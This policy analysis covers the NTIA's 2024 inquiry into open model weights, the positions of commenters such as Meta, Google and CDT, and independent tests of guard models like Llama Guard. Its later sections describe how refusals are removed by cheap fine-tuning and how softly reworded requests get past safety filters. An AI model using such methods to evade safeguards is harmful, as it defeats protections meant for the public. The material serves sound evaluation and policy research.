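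Google listed six ways in which open weights raise a model's risk. Most of them restate the point that the developer loses control of the model, but two are different. Flaws in an open model can pass into the models that other people derive from it, and some capabilities may appear only after wide use, so a developer may release weights on the "false premise of limited marginal risk". Google also said that a model's abilities can change after release, citing a 2023 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues on improvements that people make after training, such as software that organizes how a model works through a problem. Most of the improvements in the survey raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A test that finds a model harmless may therefore be out of date a year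 later, when the weights are still in circulation.

The toolkit also fits Google's request to the government that legal responsibility usually fall on whoever is closest to the end use of a product, since the original developer can't verify what people do with an open model. Google would then be giving safety tools to the companies that carry the liability. This makes sense for a business with a customer-service bot, but it does little about fraudsters, who are already liable and whom the police have to find first. Google also called for frameworks to make sure the original developers follow good safety practices.

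### A presumption against release

Google said that the benefits of many open models still significantly outweighed the risks, despite signs of misuse, so it was not asking NTIA to restrict models already released. It then described a "potential future class of models" with capabilities, such as speeding up the development of hacking tools, that might call for a presumption against releasing their weights. Later in the comment, Google called this a "strong presumption".

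It also suggested that guidelines could ask developers of the most capable models to offer them first through more controlled channels, such as an API (an interface through which outside software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers), for an extended period without major safety incidents. This would give regulators a record of real use, which toolkits can't provide, before the developer irreversibly releases the weights.

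A year without incidents behind an API doesn't show what a model would do after someone retrained it, because users of a hosted model work through the developer's filters and can't modify the weights freely. A developer would still need to run a worst-case fine-tuning test as well as observe the waiting period. Google also didn't say how long an "extended period" is or which incidents count as major, so a developer that decided both for itself could make the rule as easy to meet as it liked.

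In a footnote near the end, Google urged the Commerce Department to be cautious about restricting releases before government, civil society and industry had agreed on more precise definitions. It especially objected to rules based on a single measure, such as training computation. But it wanted governments and experts to set thresholds beyond which developers should not share weights, and wrote that laboratories should not settle these questions alone. It favored caution by default in releasing a class of models it expected soon, with developers held to this by guidelines rather than a law.

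### Why Google and Meta asked for different things

The obvious explanation is commercial. Google was selling access to Gemini through its cloud platform and releasing weights only for much smaller models, so an API-first rule matched its existing practice. Meta released the weights of its leading language models and would have had to change its practice under the same rule. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense policy think tank, Withers (2024) pointed out that releasing weights can reduce the money a developer makes from a model. He gave the example of the French company Mistral, which had released the weights of its earlier flagship models but offered Mistral Large only through online interfaces and APIs.

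The incentive was real, but it can't be the whole explanation. If Google had wanted to hold back a rival, it would probably have asked for a binding rule, but it asked for guidelines and warned against hasty restrictions. Groups with no models to sell also divided along similar lines. Withers leaned toward Google's side, while the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that defends civil liberties online, came closer to Meta's. CDT (2024) argued that nobody had yet adequately shown a substantial marginal risk from existing or imminent open models, and that the government needed more evidence before imposing broad restrictions.

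Model size is another possible explanation for Google's request. The larger Gemma model had 7 billion parameters, below the "tens of billions" in the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, whereas Llama 2 went up to 70 billion. Google could therefore call for strict treatment of the most capable models without raising doubts about its own recent open releases. But Google itself argued that size is a poor guide to risk, since a small specialized model may be more dangerous in its own field than a large general one. Gemma's size also doesn't establish why Google made the request.

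Meta and Google held similar views of the facts about risk. Both accepted marginal risk as the right measure, conceded that a capable person can remove safeguards, and thought the science of evaluation was immature. Meta concluded that this immaturity made mandatory tests premature. Google concluded that developers should hold open models to a higher standard because nobody could measure capabilities well, and thought that this uncertainty grows as models approach the frontier.

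The disagreement over who should bear the consequences of uncertainty is real, and it best explains why the two requests differ. It is partly tied to commercial interests, though, because it is easier to be cautious about a step a company has no plans to take. The documents don't show how much each factor contributed. Google's fine-tuning tests on Gemma are some evidence that its caution affected its conduct, since it spent effort looking for weapons skills in models that were unlikely to have any.

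### Whose evidence the other commenters used

NTIA reported 332 comments, while the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives the number as 362. The few discussed below can't represent them all, but they cover a wide range of interests.

| Commenter | Position on open weights | Use of developers' safety programs | Use of independent research |
|---|---|---|---|
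| Meta | Minimize restrictions | Cites its own throughout | Some |
| Google | Presumption against release for a future class of models | Cites its own and states limits | Some |
| SIIA | Judge each model by its risks, and define "dual-use" narrowly | Cites Google's release of Gemma and companies' voluntary commitments | Relies on one framework for marginal risk |
| Hugging Face | Target harmful uses, whether the model is open or closed | Warns against relying on developers' evaluations | Most of its case |
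| CDT | No broad restrictions without better evidence | Cites developers' studies of misuse, but no toolkit as evidence of safety | Most of its case |
| Withers | Consider discouraging release of the most advanced US models | None in the excerpts that CNAS published | A little |

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group of about 375 companies that include AI developers, came closest to repeating the developers' own case. In its *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024), SIIA presented Gemma as "a responsible, transparent approach to public release" and cited Google's own usage policy, model card and technical report. As evidence that developers of open models were working harder to reduce risks before release, it cited the voluntary commitments that eight more companies had made to the White House in September 2023, which were promises rather than test results.

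SIIA also argued that a large model should not count as dual-use under the executive order if its safeguards made it extremely difficult to modify for weapons work, major cyberattacks or escaping human control. The order covered models even if their developers shipped them with technical safeguards, but SIIA's reading is coherent because the order referred to models that someone "could easily" modify. For an open-weight model, the argument depends on safeguards that survive fine-tuning. SIIA named none, and Google had just told the same agency that its own safeguards could be vulnerable.

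Hugging Face runs the most widely used platform for sharing models and has an evident interest in open release, yet it made the sharpest criticism of developers' evidence. It wrote that evaluations developers run themselves "may underplay limitations and harms of a model", often unintentionally. It cited misleading choices of metric, test questions that had leaked into training data, and companies that reported scores for a different version of a model than the one in their products. It wanted access for outside organizations with no direct relationship to the developer, and noted that this doesn't require full release, because an independent body can grant access for particular research projects. Such access would allow outside testing before weights go public, whereas the usual argument for openness relies on scrutiny after release.

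Hugging Face also said that if the government set up a reporting system, companies should start by reporting which replicable evaluations they had run rather than their red-teaming results. Anyone can repeat such evaluations, whereas red-teaming results depend heavily on who took part and what they tried. But a fixed set of tests may miss the inventive attacks that red-teaming is meant to find, so a regulator would have reason to ask for both. Hugging Face's examples from its own work were mostly decisions about data and hosting. For instance, a project it took part in had removed known malware from a coding model's training data, and it had restricted a model that readily produced harassing text. Removing malware from the training data can make misuse harder even after the weights are public, although someone who has collected malware can still fine-tune the model on it.

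CDT also cited Meta's Purple Llama announcement, but only for its figure of 100 million downloads, as evidence that people wanted open models. To argue that the risks were unproven, it cited experiments. A RAND study had teams plan a biological attack with or without a language model and found no statistically significant difference in the viability of their plans. OpenAI's similar test of GPT-4 found small improvements that were also not significant. These experiments are the strongest kind of evidence that any of these commenters cited because, like Meta's later study of Llama 3, they had a comparison group. But they may have been too small to detect a real difference, and results for 2023 models don't carry over to later ones. CDT also assumed that chemical and nuclear tests would give similar results, while acknowledging that nobody had published any.

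CDT also argued that closed models have fragile safeguards. Researchers led by Xiangyu Qi had largely undermined the refusals of Llama 2 and, through OpenAI's service, GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning each on fewer than 100 harmful examples. A separate team broke GPT-4's protections 95% of the time after fine-tuning it on 340 examples. CDT concluded that weak guardrails may not be a key difference between open and closed models. But it conceded that companies running closed models can respond to misuse in ways that no one can when a model runs on the offender's own computer. Microsoft changed its filters after people used its image generator to make fake sexual pictures of Taylor Swift, and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs blocked the user behind robocalls that imitated President Biden.

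The same problem affects CDT's evidence on hacking. CDT cited Microsoft and OpenAI's finding that attackers who used their models had changed their behavior only incrementally. The companies could monitor those attackers because they hosted the models, and attackers who expect to be monitored have a reason to go elsewhere.

Hugging Face and Withers disagree about hostile governments. Hugging Face thought that governments would rather build their own models and so wouldn't need open weights. Withers argued that export controls on chips limit what China can train, and that downloading American weights gets around those controls. A government might also fine-tune a downloaded model on data the public lacks, such as records of how people developed working cyberattacks. His argument is more convincing for countries short of chips. But he noted that leading Chinese laboratories had already used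 the design of Meta's Llama models to train their own to a similar standard, and keeping weights private wouldn't make a published design unavailable. He suggested encouraging the spread of American models that were about as good as China's or slightly better, and discouraging the spread of the most advanced ones.

Other groups took stronger positions for or against openness. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. In *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) drew on the history of open-source software to argue for openness. The Open Technology Institute's *OTI Urges NTIA to Encourage the Development of a Strong Open-Source AI* (2024) asked for policies that would help an open ecosystem grow. OpenAI (2024) began its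 comment by saying there are "many paths to safe and beneficial AI".

CDT defended open release about as firmly as Meta did, but without relying on a filter, a bounty or a contest. The developer studies it found useful measured misuse, and one had a comparison group. Even without the toolkits, the docket contained a serious case for openness based on evidence about marginal risk.

### Where the comparison with open-source software fails

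Several commenters defended open weights by comparing them with open-source software, which anyone can inspect and repair. SIIA wrote that the overall lesson of open-source software was that openness had made it safer, though it granted that models carry different risks. Withers explained why the lesson doesn't transfer well.

With ordinary software, he argued, the danger is that someone will exploit a flaw in the code and harm its users. When more people read the code, someone finds and patches the flaw sooner. A powerful model adds another danger, because the person running it may want to do harm. Access to the weights helps that person, because training a model to refuse generally leaves the underlying ability in place, and users can reverse that training fairly cheaply.

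Inspecting a model's weights also reveals less than inspecting source code, which other programmers can read. Weights are numbers produced by training, and nobody can read through them to find the faulty line. Withers considered it impractical to isolate particular bugs or hidden backdoors in a neural network, let alone prove that it will behave reliably. Even when researchers understand a weakness in broad terms, they usually have no straightforward way to fix it. CDT supported openness but accepted most of this, and agreed that malicious users have a motive to keep an unpatched version.

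CDT explained that people with the weights can trace how each part of an input affects the output, which lets them find attacks much more efficiently than by sending prompts and reading the responses. Researchers had used Vicuna, a chatbot built on Llama, to develop attacks that they then tried on GPT-4. Withers agreed that access to weights seems to help people discover particularly strong attacks, and expected customers to want to know how well a model resists them. On this account, public scrutiny of open weights helps people find a model's weaknesses much more than it helps them fix the copies already in use.

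## What the NTIA's 2024 report did with the evidence

NTIA's July 2024 report to the President, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, does not mention Purple Llama, Llama Guard, CyberSecEval, the DEF CON event or Google's toolkit in its text, appendix or endnotes. Meta and Google had described these programs in comments that the report cites on other points. Meta still got most of what it wanted, because NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time".

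### A demanding version of marginal risk

Commenters broadly agreed that NTIA should measure marginal risk. On pages 10 and 11, NTIA narrows this to risks that meet three conditions:

1. The risk is greater when a model's weights are public than when they stay private.
2. It is greater than the risk from other tools, such as search engines, and from AI models that fall outside the executive order's definition.
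3. It comes from models that developers have yet to release, and it exceeds the risk from weights that are already public.

The condition about future models matters most for proposals to restrict weights, since a restriction can do little about copies already in circulation. For example, blocking the release of a model that writes convincing phishing emails makes nobody safer if a free model from last year writes them just as well. But NTIA cautions that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another one. That caution counts against Meta's argument that weights of similar quality would be public anyway.

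It is hard to show that a future model meets these conditions. Researchers mostly study released models, which gives them a baseline but little evidence about the next release. NTIA warned that evidence for restrictions "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released", when it is too late to withhold the open ones.

Developers can produce better evidence because they have the weights before anyone else. Meta's weapons tests on Llama 2 and Google's fine-tuning tests on Gemma were therefore probably the most relevant evidence either company had. NTIA's report cites neither set of tests. NTIA may have had good reasons, since neither company gave NTIA scores and Gemma was too small to fall within the review.

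NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future, but its findings on particular harms differed considerably. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it writes on page 15 that no current model, open or closed, offers more help than information already on the internet. The endnote to that sentence cites no supporting study, only a possible counterexample, Google's protein-structure model AlphaFold. Elsewhere on the same page, NTIA calls the comparison with closed models and search engines unclear. The claim is therefore less secure than it looks, though nearby endnotes cite the RAND study of attack planning that CDT had used.

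NTIA again found the added risk unclear for cyberattacks. Citing the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, it thought that open weights might help attackers most in the near term with phishing and similar deception. Meta had chosen phishing as its example of a risk that open models hardly change. Officials wrote on page 16 that Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers steal employees' login details. Their endnote omits the "may", although both passages rely on a news story about findings by the security company CrowdStrike.

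NTIA clearly found added risk only for sexual images. It concluded on page 25 that open models had increased the risk of child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images beyond that posed by closed models and older technology. One of its main examples was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator with 860 million parameters, far below the executive order's threshold. A restriction on large models would not have covered it. Llama Guard and CyberSecEval had no bearing on the problem because they deal with text and code.

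### What officials took from the developers

NTIA cites Meta's comment in two endnotes. One lists Meta among seventeen commenters who favored a marginal risk analysis. The other records Meta's view that nobody can give a general estimate of how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Other commenters in the same note estimated the gap at about six months to a year and a half, and NTIA settled on "months or years".

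NTIA cites Google's comment in four endnotes, to support the points that openness is a matter of degree, that open models help safety research, that standardized tests help people monitor risk, and that open models may accelerate harms such as deepfakes and disinformation. It cites CDT's comment in a dozen endnotes, and the paper on marginal risk by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues in more than a dozen.

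| Claim by Meta or Google | What NTIA did with it | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Officials should measure marginal risk | Adopted it and added the condition about future models | 10–11 |
| Outside scrutiny makes models safer | Adopted it, but noted that thorough testing takes more than the weights | 17–19 |
| Closed models have weak safeguards too | Qualified it, because some defenses for closed models don't work reliably on open ones | 8, 14 |
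| Restrictions would help foreign competitors | Qualified it, because open weights could also help rival countries' armed forces | 19–22, 36–37 |
| Mandatory tests are premature (Meta) | Recommended compelling audits where appropriate | 3, 40–41 |
| Developers should presumptively not release some future models (Google) | Kept the option of restricting them, without a presumption | 40, 45 |
| Developers' toolkits and red-teaming support responsible release | Did not mention them | None |

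The report also mentions other organizations' safety tools. On page 17, NTIA counts published toolkits for defending against cyberattacks among the benefits of openness, citing a page by the security company Wiz and an article about an open-source security guide. Another endnote quotes a Brookings Institution article that praises free tools from IBM and Microsoft for detecting bias in AI systems. NTIA also credits open models with spurring new benchmarks, citing MLCommons. It was evidently willing to treat free tools and tests as a public good, but it did not use them as evidence that a particular model was safe to release.

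NTIA treated the companies' written rules for dangerous capabilities slightly more favorably. On page 39, it remarks that several developers had published frameworks for detecting and reducing risk, which could become a basis for industry norms. Its two examples are OpenAI and Anthropic, which were then keeping the weights of their leading models private. The remark comes in a discussion of leaving the matter to industry, an approach NTIA went on to reject.

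### What removable safeguards mean for toolkits

On page 8, NTIA writes that hostile users can fine-tune the safeguards out of an open model and pass the altered copy on, "ultimately limiting the value of mitigation techniques". The endnote supports this claim poorly, citing a news article about the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model and a paper on deceptive behavior that survives safety training. A few pages later, NTIA cites better evidence from Pranav Gade and colleagues, who in 2023 removed the safety training from a mid-sized Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 while keeping its abilities.

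This reasoning also applies to toolkits. NTIA lists content filters, blocklists and "prompt shields", which try to catch attempts to bypass the other protections, and says on page 14 that people with the weights can strip such features. Llama Guard is a content filter, and officials had already heard from Google, a developer, as well as from critics, that people can bypass such filters.

Still, a limited mitigation can be worth having. On page 18, NTIA describes a business that turns an open model into an online therapy chatbot. Such a business can add filters for harmful mental health advice that the original developer might never have thought of. A filter that the business can retrain, such as Llama Guard, suits this purpose well.

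The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which advises on protecting computer networks, offered the clearest way to reconcile the two points in a May 2024 comment. It separated harms that the people deploying a model don't want, such as a security hole in a power company's software, from harms that they intend. NTIA adopted the distinction and judged unwanted harms easier to prevent. On this view, a safety toolkit is good evidence about unwanted harms but close to worthless as evidence about intended ones. Restrictions on weights are mostly a response to intended harms.

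Some protections could in principle remain in the weights after release. A developer might weaken a model's ability to produce dangerous information before publishing it, leaving less for an attacker to recover. NTIA mentions this approach on page 14 and says that people still had little technical understanding of how well different safeguards work. A developer who wanted to change officials' minds about misuse could have sponsored research on how well this safeguard works, with outsiders trying to retrain the missing knowledge into the model.

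### The recommended cycle

The NTIA recommended that the federal government collect evidence on open models, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and act when the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. It conceded that the government didn't yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them.

To collect evidence, the government would encourage standards and, "if appropriate", compel audits and disclosures. The passage on compulsory audits, on page 41, is mainly about closed models. NTIA expected open models to match the abilities of the leading closed ones within months or years, so auditing those closed models gives early warning about future open ones. For open models, it wanted criteria for deciding which ones developers should test before publishing the weights, with the results made public where possible. An endnote refers to the agency's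 earlier preference for independent audits.

A sponsored program could supply some of this. If a developer ran a benchmark such as CyberSecEval on a model before release, and published the method and scores, officials would have a figure to track. But to satisfy the preference for independence, someone outside the company would need to run the benchmark, or at least check the work, before the weights were released.

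Contests and bounties also resemble the external research that NTIA wanted to support, but they differ in who pays and what they pay for. The agency proposed federal research grants, or free computing time through a planned national research resource. It wanted studies of technical and other ways to reduce risk, and of how models affect privacy, human behavior and the difficulty of making weapons. A bounty usually pays for a flaw in the sponsor's own product, so a researcher who concludes that the company shouldn't have released the model at all might have trouble getting paid.

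Evaluating the evidence involves measuring what NTIA calls the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its arrival in an open one. Officials have that long to prepare, because they can't wholly remove a capability once it is in public weights. No company can measure the runway from its own models alone. CyberSecEval helps somewhat, because Meta's researchers ran the same requests on Llama and GPT models. Repeating those tests on each generation would show roughly how far apart open and closed models were at helping with cyberattacks, provided the testers also fine-tuned the open models as an attacker might.

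The appendix gives an example of how officials might then decide, using the risk that AI enables more people to make a weapon. Officials would estimate how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, from a specialized doctorate to no training. They would also estimate how hard the materials are to buy, from those sold by a heavily regulated supplier to those sold in a local shop. They would then look up the combination of the two estimates in a grid.

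If someone with a specialized master's degree could do it with materials from a specialty supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the options are to restrict some models or to restrict the materials. If the supplier is heavily regulated, the grid calls for no action. But if an average member of the public could do it, the grid calls for restricting models even when the supplier is heavily regulated. NTIA stressed that the template illustrates the process and doesn't propose real thresholds.

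The grid makes it easier to see what was missing from the developers' red-teaming. Red-teaming is well suited to filling it in, and officials would begin by having experts red-team the most advanced open and closed models. But they would also need the experts' estimate of how much expertise the model replaces. Meta reported how many people took part, which doesn't help anyone choose a column. A developer could publish its results in this form without giving away any recipe, and those results would bear directly on whether to release the weights, especially if testers had first removed the model's refusals.

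Toolkits would be possible responses at the end of the cycle. On page 46, NTIA says that in many cases people can reduce risk most effectively "downstream of the model weights", and it suggests better content moderation, email filters that catch targeted phishing, and controls on physical materials. This is close to Meta's argument about phishing. A free classifier could help a platform moderate content, but officials couldn't use it to determine whether a model had crossed a threshold.

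### Whether the programs influenced the outcome

NTIA's recommendations resemble Meta's requests in several ways. NTIA recommended against restrictions for now, and it supported standardized testing and a role for the AI Safety Institute in testing leading models before and after deployment. Someone who knew only the two documents might think that Meta's arguments, including those about its toolkits, had persuaded NTIA.

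However, many commenters wanted roughly the same result, including CDT and others that had no safety programs to cite. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, said the evidence did not support government restrictions, and NTIA quotes GitHub in an endnote. The option of restricting future models is closer to Google's position than to Meta's.

Officials also gave reasons of their own, none of which depended on Meta's release of Llama Guard. They argued on page 40 that banning releases now would stop people from gathering the evidence needed to judge the risks. They listed other drawbacks, such as slower safety research and investment moving abroad. They doubted that American limits would achieve much if other countries kept publishing capable models, and they noted that a ban might face a First Amendment challenge.

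The argument about outside scrutiny is the only one the programs might have supported, since Meta offered them as examples of such scrutiny. But NTIA supported that argument with other material, such as a trade association's comment that open models are easier to test and a Mozilla project on auditing tools. Its endnotes also include an objection from RAND and another commenter, Anthony Barrett, that controlled access for researchers can provide many of the same benefits without publishing the weights. For a regulator, this is a stronger objection than any complaint about the quality of Meta's toolkit.

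The programs may still have influenced the report. NTIA says that it based its findings "in large part" on the comments and its meetings with experts. Officials who read that a company had tested its models and given away filters may have been less inclined to see open release as reckless, and the endnotes wouldn't show that influence. The written record supports only the conclusion that officials didn't rely on the programs for any stated finding.

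Officials neither endorsed nor criticized the developers' claims, so their silence doesn't settle the charge of safety-washing either. Meta's claim about the safety of Code Llama went into the docket, and NTIA didn't publicly ask for figures to support it. An agency that wants better evidence next time might benefit from explaining which evidence it set aside and why.

### What became of the recommendations

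NTIA was advising the President, so its recommendations were not binding. They also relied on other parts of the same executive order. An endnote cites Section 4.2(a), which provided for the government to obtain red-team results from developers of certain powerful models, as an example of evidence collection already under way. President Trump rescinded the order, including that provision, on January 20, 2025, about six months after the report came out.

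In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the job of testing AI systems for national security risks through voluntary agreements with companies. In September 2025, the center published tests of three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek alongside American models, including gpt-oss, and found the DeepSeek models much easier to trick into following malicious instructions.

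This is the kind of monitoring NTIA had in mind, in which a public body tests open models and compares them with closed ones. The tests did not require DeepSeek's cooperation because anyone could download the model weights. But because the weights were already public, the results came too late to affect the decision to publish them.

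## Safety classifiers and benchmarks under outside testing

NTIA's 2024 report didn't say how well developers' safety tools work. Outside researchers have since tested many of them, which was possible because developers publish the weights of their safety classifiers as well as their main models. The results matter most to businesses choosing a filter.

### How a guard model screens a conversation

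A guard model is a language model that a developer has fine-tuned to work as a safety classifier. Meta's Llama Guard was an early example, and Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard came later. When a business puts Llama Guard around a chatbot, a message goes through these steps:

1. The business's software takes the user's prompt and puts it inside a longer instruction to Llama Guard. The instruction lists the prohibited categories with a description of each, and says whether to judge the user's message or the chatbot's reply.
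2. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe". If it writes "unsafe", it adds the numbers of the categories that the message violates.
3. The software reads the verdict and either passes the prompt to the chatbot or shows the user a standard refusal.
4. If the chatbot replies, the software sends the conversation to Llama Guard again, with an instruction to judge the reply.
5. The software shows the reply or withholds it.

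The second check is useful because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard should pass the question and flag the reply as criminal planning.

Llama Guard also assigns a probability to the word "unsafe", and the business can choose how high that probability must be before its software blocks a message. A low threshold blocks more harmful messages but also more harmless ones. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a bank whose customers send 10,000 ordinary messages a day would wrongly block 100 of them, so businesses have good reason to set the threshold high and let some harmful messages through.

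The business's own software does the blocking, so whoever runs the chatbot decides whether to use the filter. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call such filters very valuable to release alongside open-weight models, but trivial for users to disable. Partly for that reason, they left content moderation tools out of their review of safeguards specific to open-weight models.

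### Meta's first results

In December 2023, Inan and colleagues scored Llama Guard by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags. The area summarizes both measures across all thresholds, and a perfect filter scores 1.

On Meta's own test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945, against 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation tool and 0.728 for Perspective, a Google tool for finding abusive comments. But Meta's red team had labeled the test prompts together with the training prompts, using the same categories, which gave Llama Guard a large advantage. On a dataset that OpenAI had built around its own rules, OpenAI's tool scored 0.856 and Llama Guard 0.847.

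The fairest comparison used ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that none of the three tools had been trained on. Llama Guard scored highest at 0.626, ahead of OpenAI's tool at 0.588. It still scored far lower than it had on Meta's data, though part of the drop may come from the dataset, since this measure tends to fall when harmful examples are rarer.

These figures supported the modest claim that Llama Guard was about as good as or better than the moderation tools available in 2023. They didn't show what share of harmful prompts would get past the filter at a false-alarm rate a business could tolerate. Inan and colleagues also warned that they had trained Llama Guard in English and couldn't promise adequate performance in other languages, and that prompt injection might get around it.

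### Independent tests in 2025 and 2026

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 935 were harmful, mostly jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model to ignore its rules) that other people had collected. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 missed 78.2% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the ordinary ones. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma missed 67.8% of the harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard did best, missing 18.0%, but it wrongly flagged 8.8% of the ordinary prompts.

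Some of Young's figures are unreliable. The prompts he lists by source add up to 1,545 rather than 1,445, and a few numbers in his text don't match his main table, so only the large differences deserve much weight.

*RealGuard* (2026), a paper introducing a competing guard model, reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 63.4% of harmful requests on a set of public benchmarks, nearly three times the share that Young found. The most likely explanation is the choice of prompts. Llama Guard sorts messages by subject, such as violence or weapons, and a prompt that only tells a chatbot to play a character without rules may not fit any of its subjects. Young counted such prompts as harmful, as would a business that wants to stop jailbreaks, but Meta trained Llama Guard for a different task.

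*RealGuard* also reports results for replies, which are worse than those for requests. Llama Guard 3 caught 53.6% of harmful replies, and its successor, Llama Guard 4, caught 52.5%. Llama Guard 4 was also no better at catching harmful requests, of which it caught 63.6%. *RealGuard* comes from the makers of a competing product, who have a reason to make Meta's look bad, but its figures for requests are much more favorable to Llama Guard than Young's.

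Young tested the guards on 145 prompts he wrote himself and on prompts from published datasets. Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of his own. Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. He suspects that some developers had trained their guards on the public prompts, though he says he can't prove it. His own prompts are also harder to label. In one of them, someone claims to work for a vendor and asks about the process for getting into the vendor database. A filter that sees only this message can't distinguish a real vendor from a fraudster.

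He also found that two guard models, one from NVIDIA and one from IBM, sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of classifying it. The NVIDIA model did this in 13.6% of its responses. Inan and colleagues had warned of a similar problem in 2023, since a guard model is still a language model and can write whatever its training allows. A business that reads only the verdict wouldn't show this text to users, but it would have no verdict on the prompt.

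Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, asked how often a filter catches harmful prompts that the chatbot would otherwise answer. This is more useful than counting every harmful prompt the filter catches, because blocking a request that the chatbot would have refused anyway adds nothing.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and used a language model to rewrite each in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same aim. Gemma 4, a Google open-weight chatbot with 31 billion parameters, answered 12 of the requests in their blunt versions and 340 in their indirect ones. The filters flagged indirect requests less often than blunt ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests and 15% of the indirect ones, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary conversations.

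Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. Llama Guard 3 let 321 of these through, and gpt-oss-safeguard, the best of the four guards that Karne tested, let 153 through. Karne graded the answers against the original request rather than the softer wording, and two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful for 297 of the 344.

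| Guard model | Harmful prompts missed (2025 test) | Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged (2025 test) | Softly worded requests missed that the chatbot answered (2026 test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 78.2% | 2.7% | 93% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 67.8% | 4.1% | Not tested |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 22.0% | 8.2% | 51% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 18.0% | 8.8% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Not tested | Not tested | 44% |

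The 2025 figures in the table are Young's and the 2026 figures are Karne's. Karne set every guard to the same 1% false alarm rate, so the last column compares them more fairly than the others do. Even at a 10% rate, the guards let through more than a third of the 344 requests on average. Combining two filters barely helped, because they tended to miss the same requests.

Karne's explanation is that filters and chatbots both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this in Qwen3Guard, Karne changed the guard's internal state to resemble its state when processing blunt text, without changing the text. The share of requests it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the test covered only one guard and one kind of intervention.

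The test is also a limited guide to real deployments. The guards saw only prompts, so a business that also screens replies might catch some of what they missed. All the requests were single messages in English.

Developers of new guard models continue to report better figures. *HaloGuard* is a family of small open guard models, and *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports a miss rate of 9.5% and a false alarm rate of 4.3% for its prompt filter. These are the developer's own results on public benchmarks, as Meta's partly were in 2023, and Young found that guards do much better on such benchmarks than on unfamiliar prompts. Papers like this also sometimes reuse other teams' comparison scores. *HaloGuard 2.0* takes its figures for ShieldGemma from the team that makes Qwen3Guard, a competitor.

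### The requests a filter never sees

Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful requests, more than any guard caught in Young's test. People send 2,000 harmful requests to copies of an open-weight model, 1,000 to copies run by businesses that keep the filter on and 1,000 to copies they run themselves without it. The filter blocks 950 requests in the first group and none in the second, so it blocks 47.5% of the total.

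The overall share of harmful requests blocked is the filter's catch rate multiplied by the share of requests that pass through it, here 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5%. Improving the catch rate to 99% would raise the result only to 49.5%. With the 63.4% catch rate that *RealGuard* reports for Llama Guard 3, it would be 31.7%. Getting more people to use the filter has a much larger effect. If 90% of requests went through it, the original filter would block 85.5%.

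Nobody knows what share of people who misuse a model avoid its safety filter, and those who do probably differ from those who don't. Someone planning a serious crime has more reason to avoid a filter than someone typing an insult into a shopping assistant, so a count of blocked requests may be a poor measure of how much harm the filter prevented.

The figure of 950 also overstates how much the filter helps the businesses that use it. Gemma 4 answered only 60 of Karne's 647 requests in their original wording, about 9%, even with eight tries at each. If the model in the example were similar, it would refuse more than 900 of the first 1,000 requests on its own, and the filter could prevent at most about 93 harmful answers. The model's refusals would also protect the public from the second group, as long as nobody removed them.

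### Removing trained refusals

Removing safeguards from open-weight models has been cheap since at least 2023, when researchers did so with a Llama 2 model for less than $200. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will lack the skill or incentive to do this, so the concern is with highly motivated people.

Lack of skill may be a weaker barrier to removing safeguards than it seems. Casper and colleagues write that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Once someone publishes an altered copy, others can download it without doing any fine-tuning themselves.

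Since about 2023, researchers have tried to build models whose safeguards survive attempts to remove them, a goal they call tamper resistance. The results up to 2026 are discouraging. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five that researchers had hardened against tampering, and could strip the safeguards from every one while largely keeping its abilities. Most of these models were small, but early results on two larger ones looked similar.

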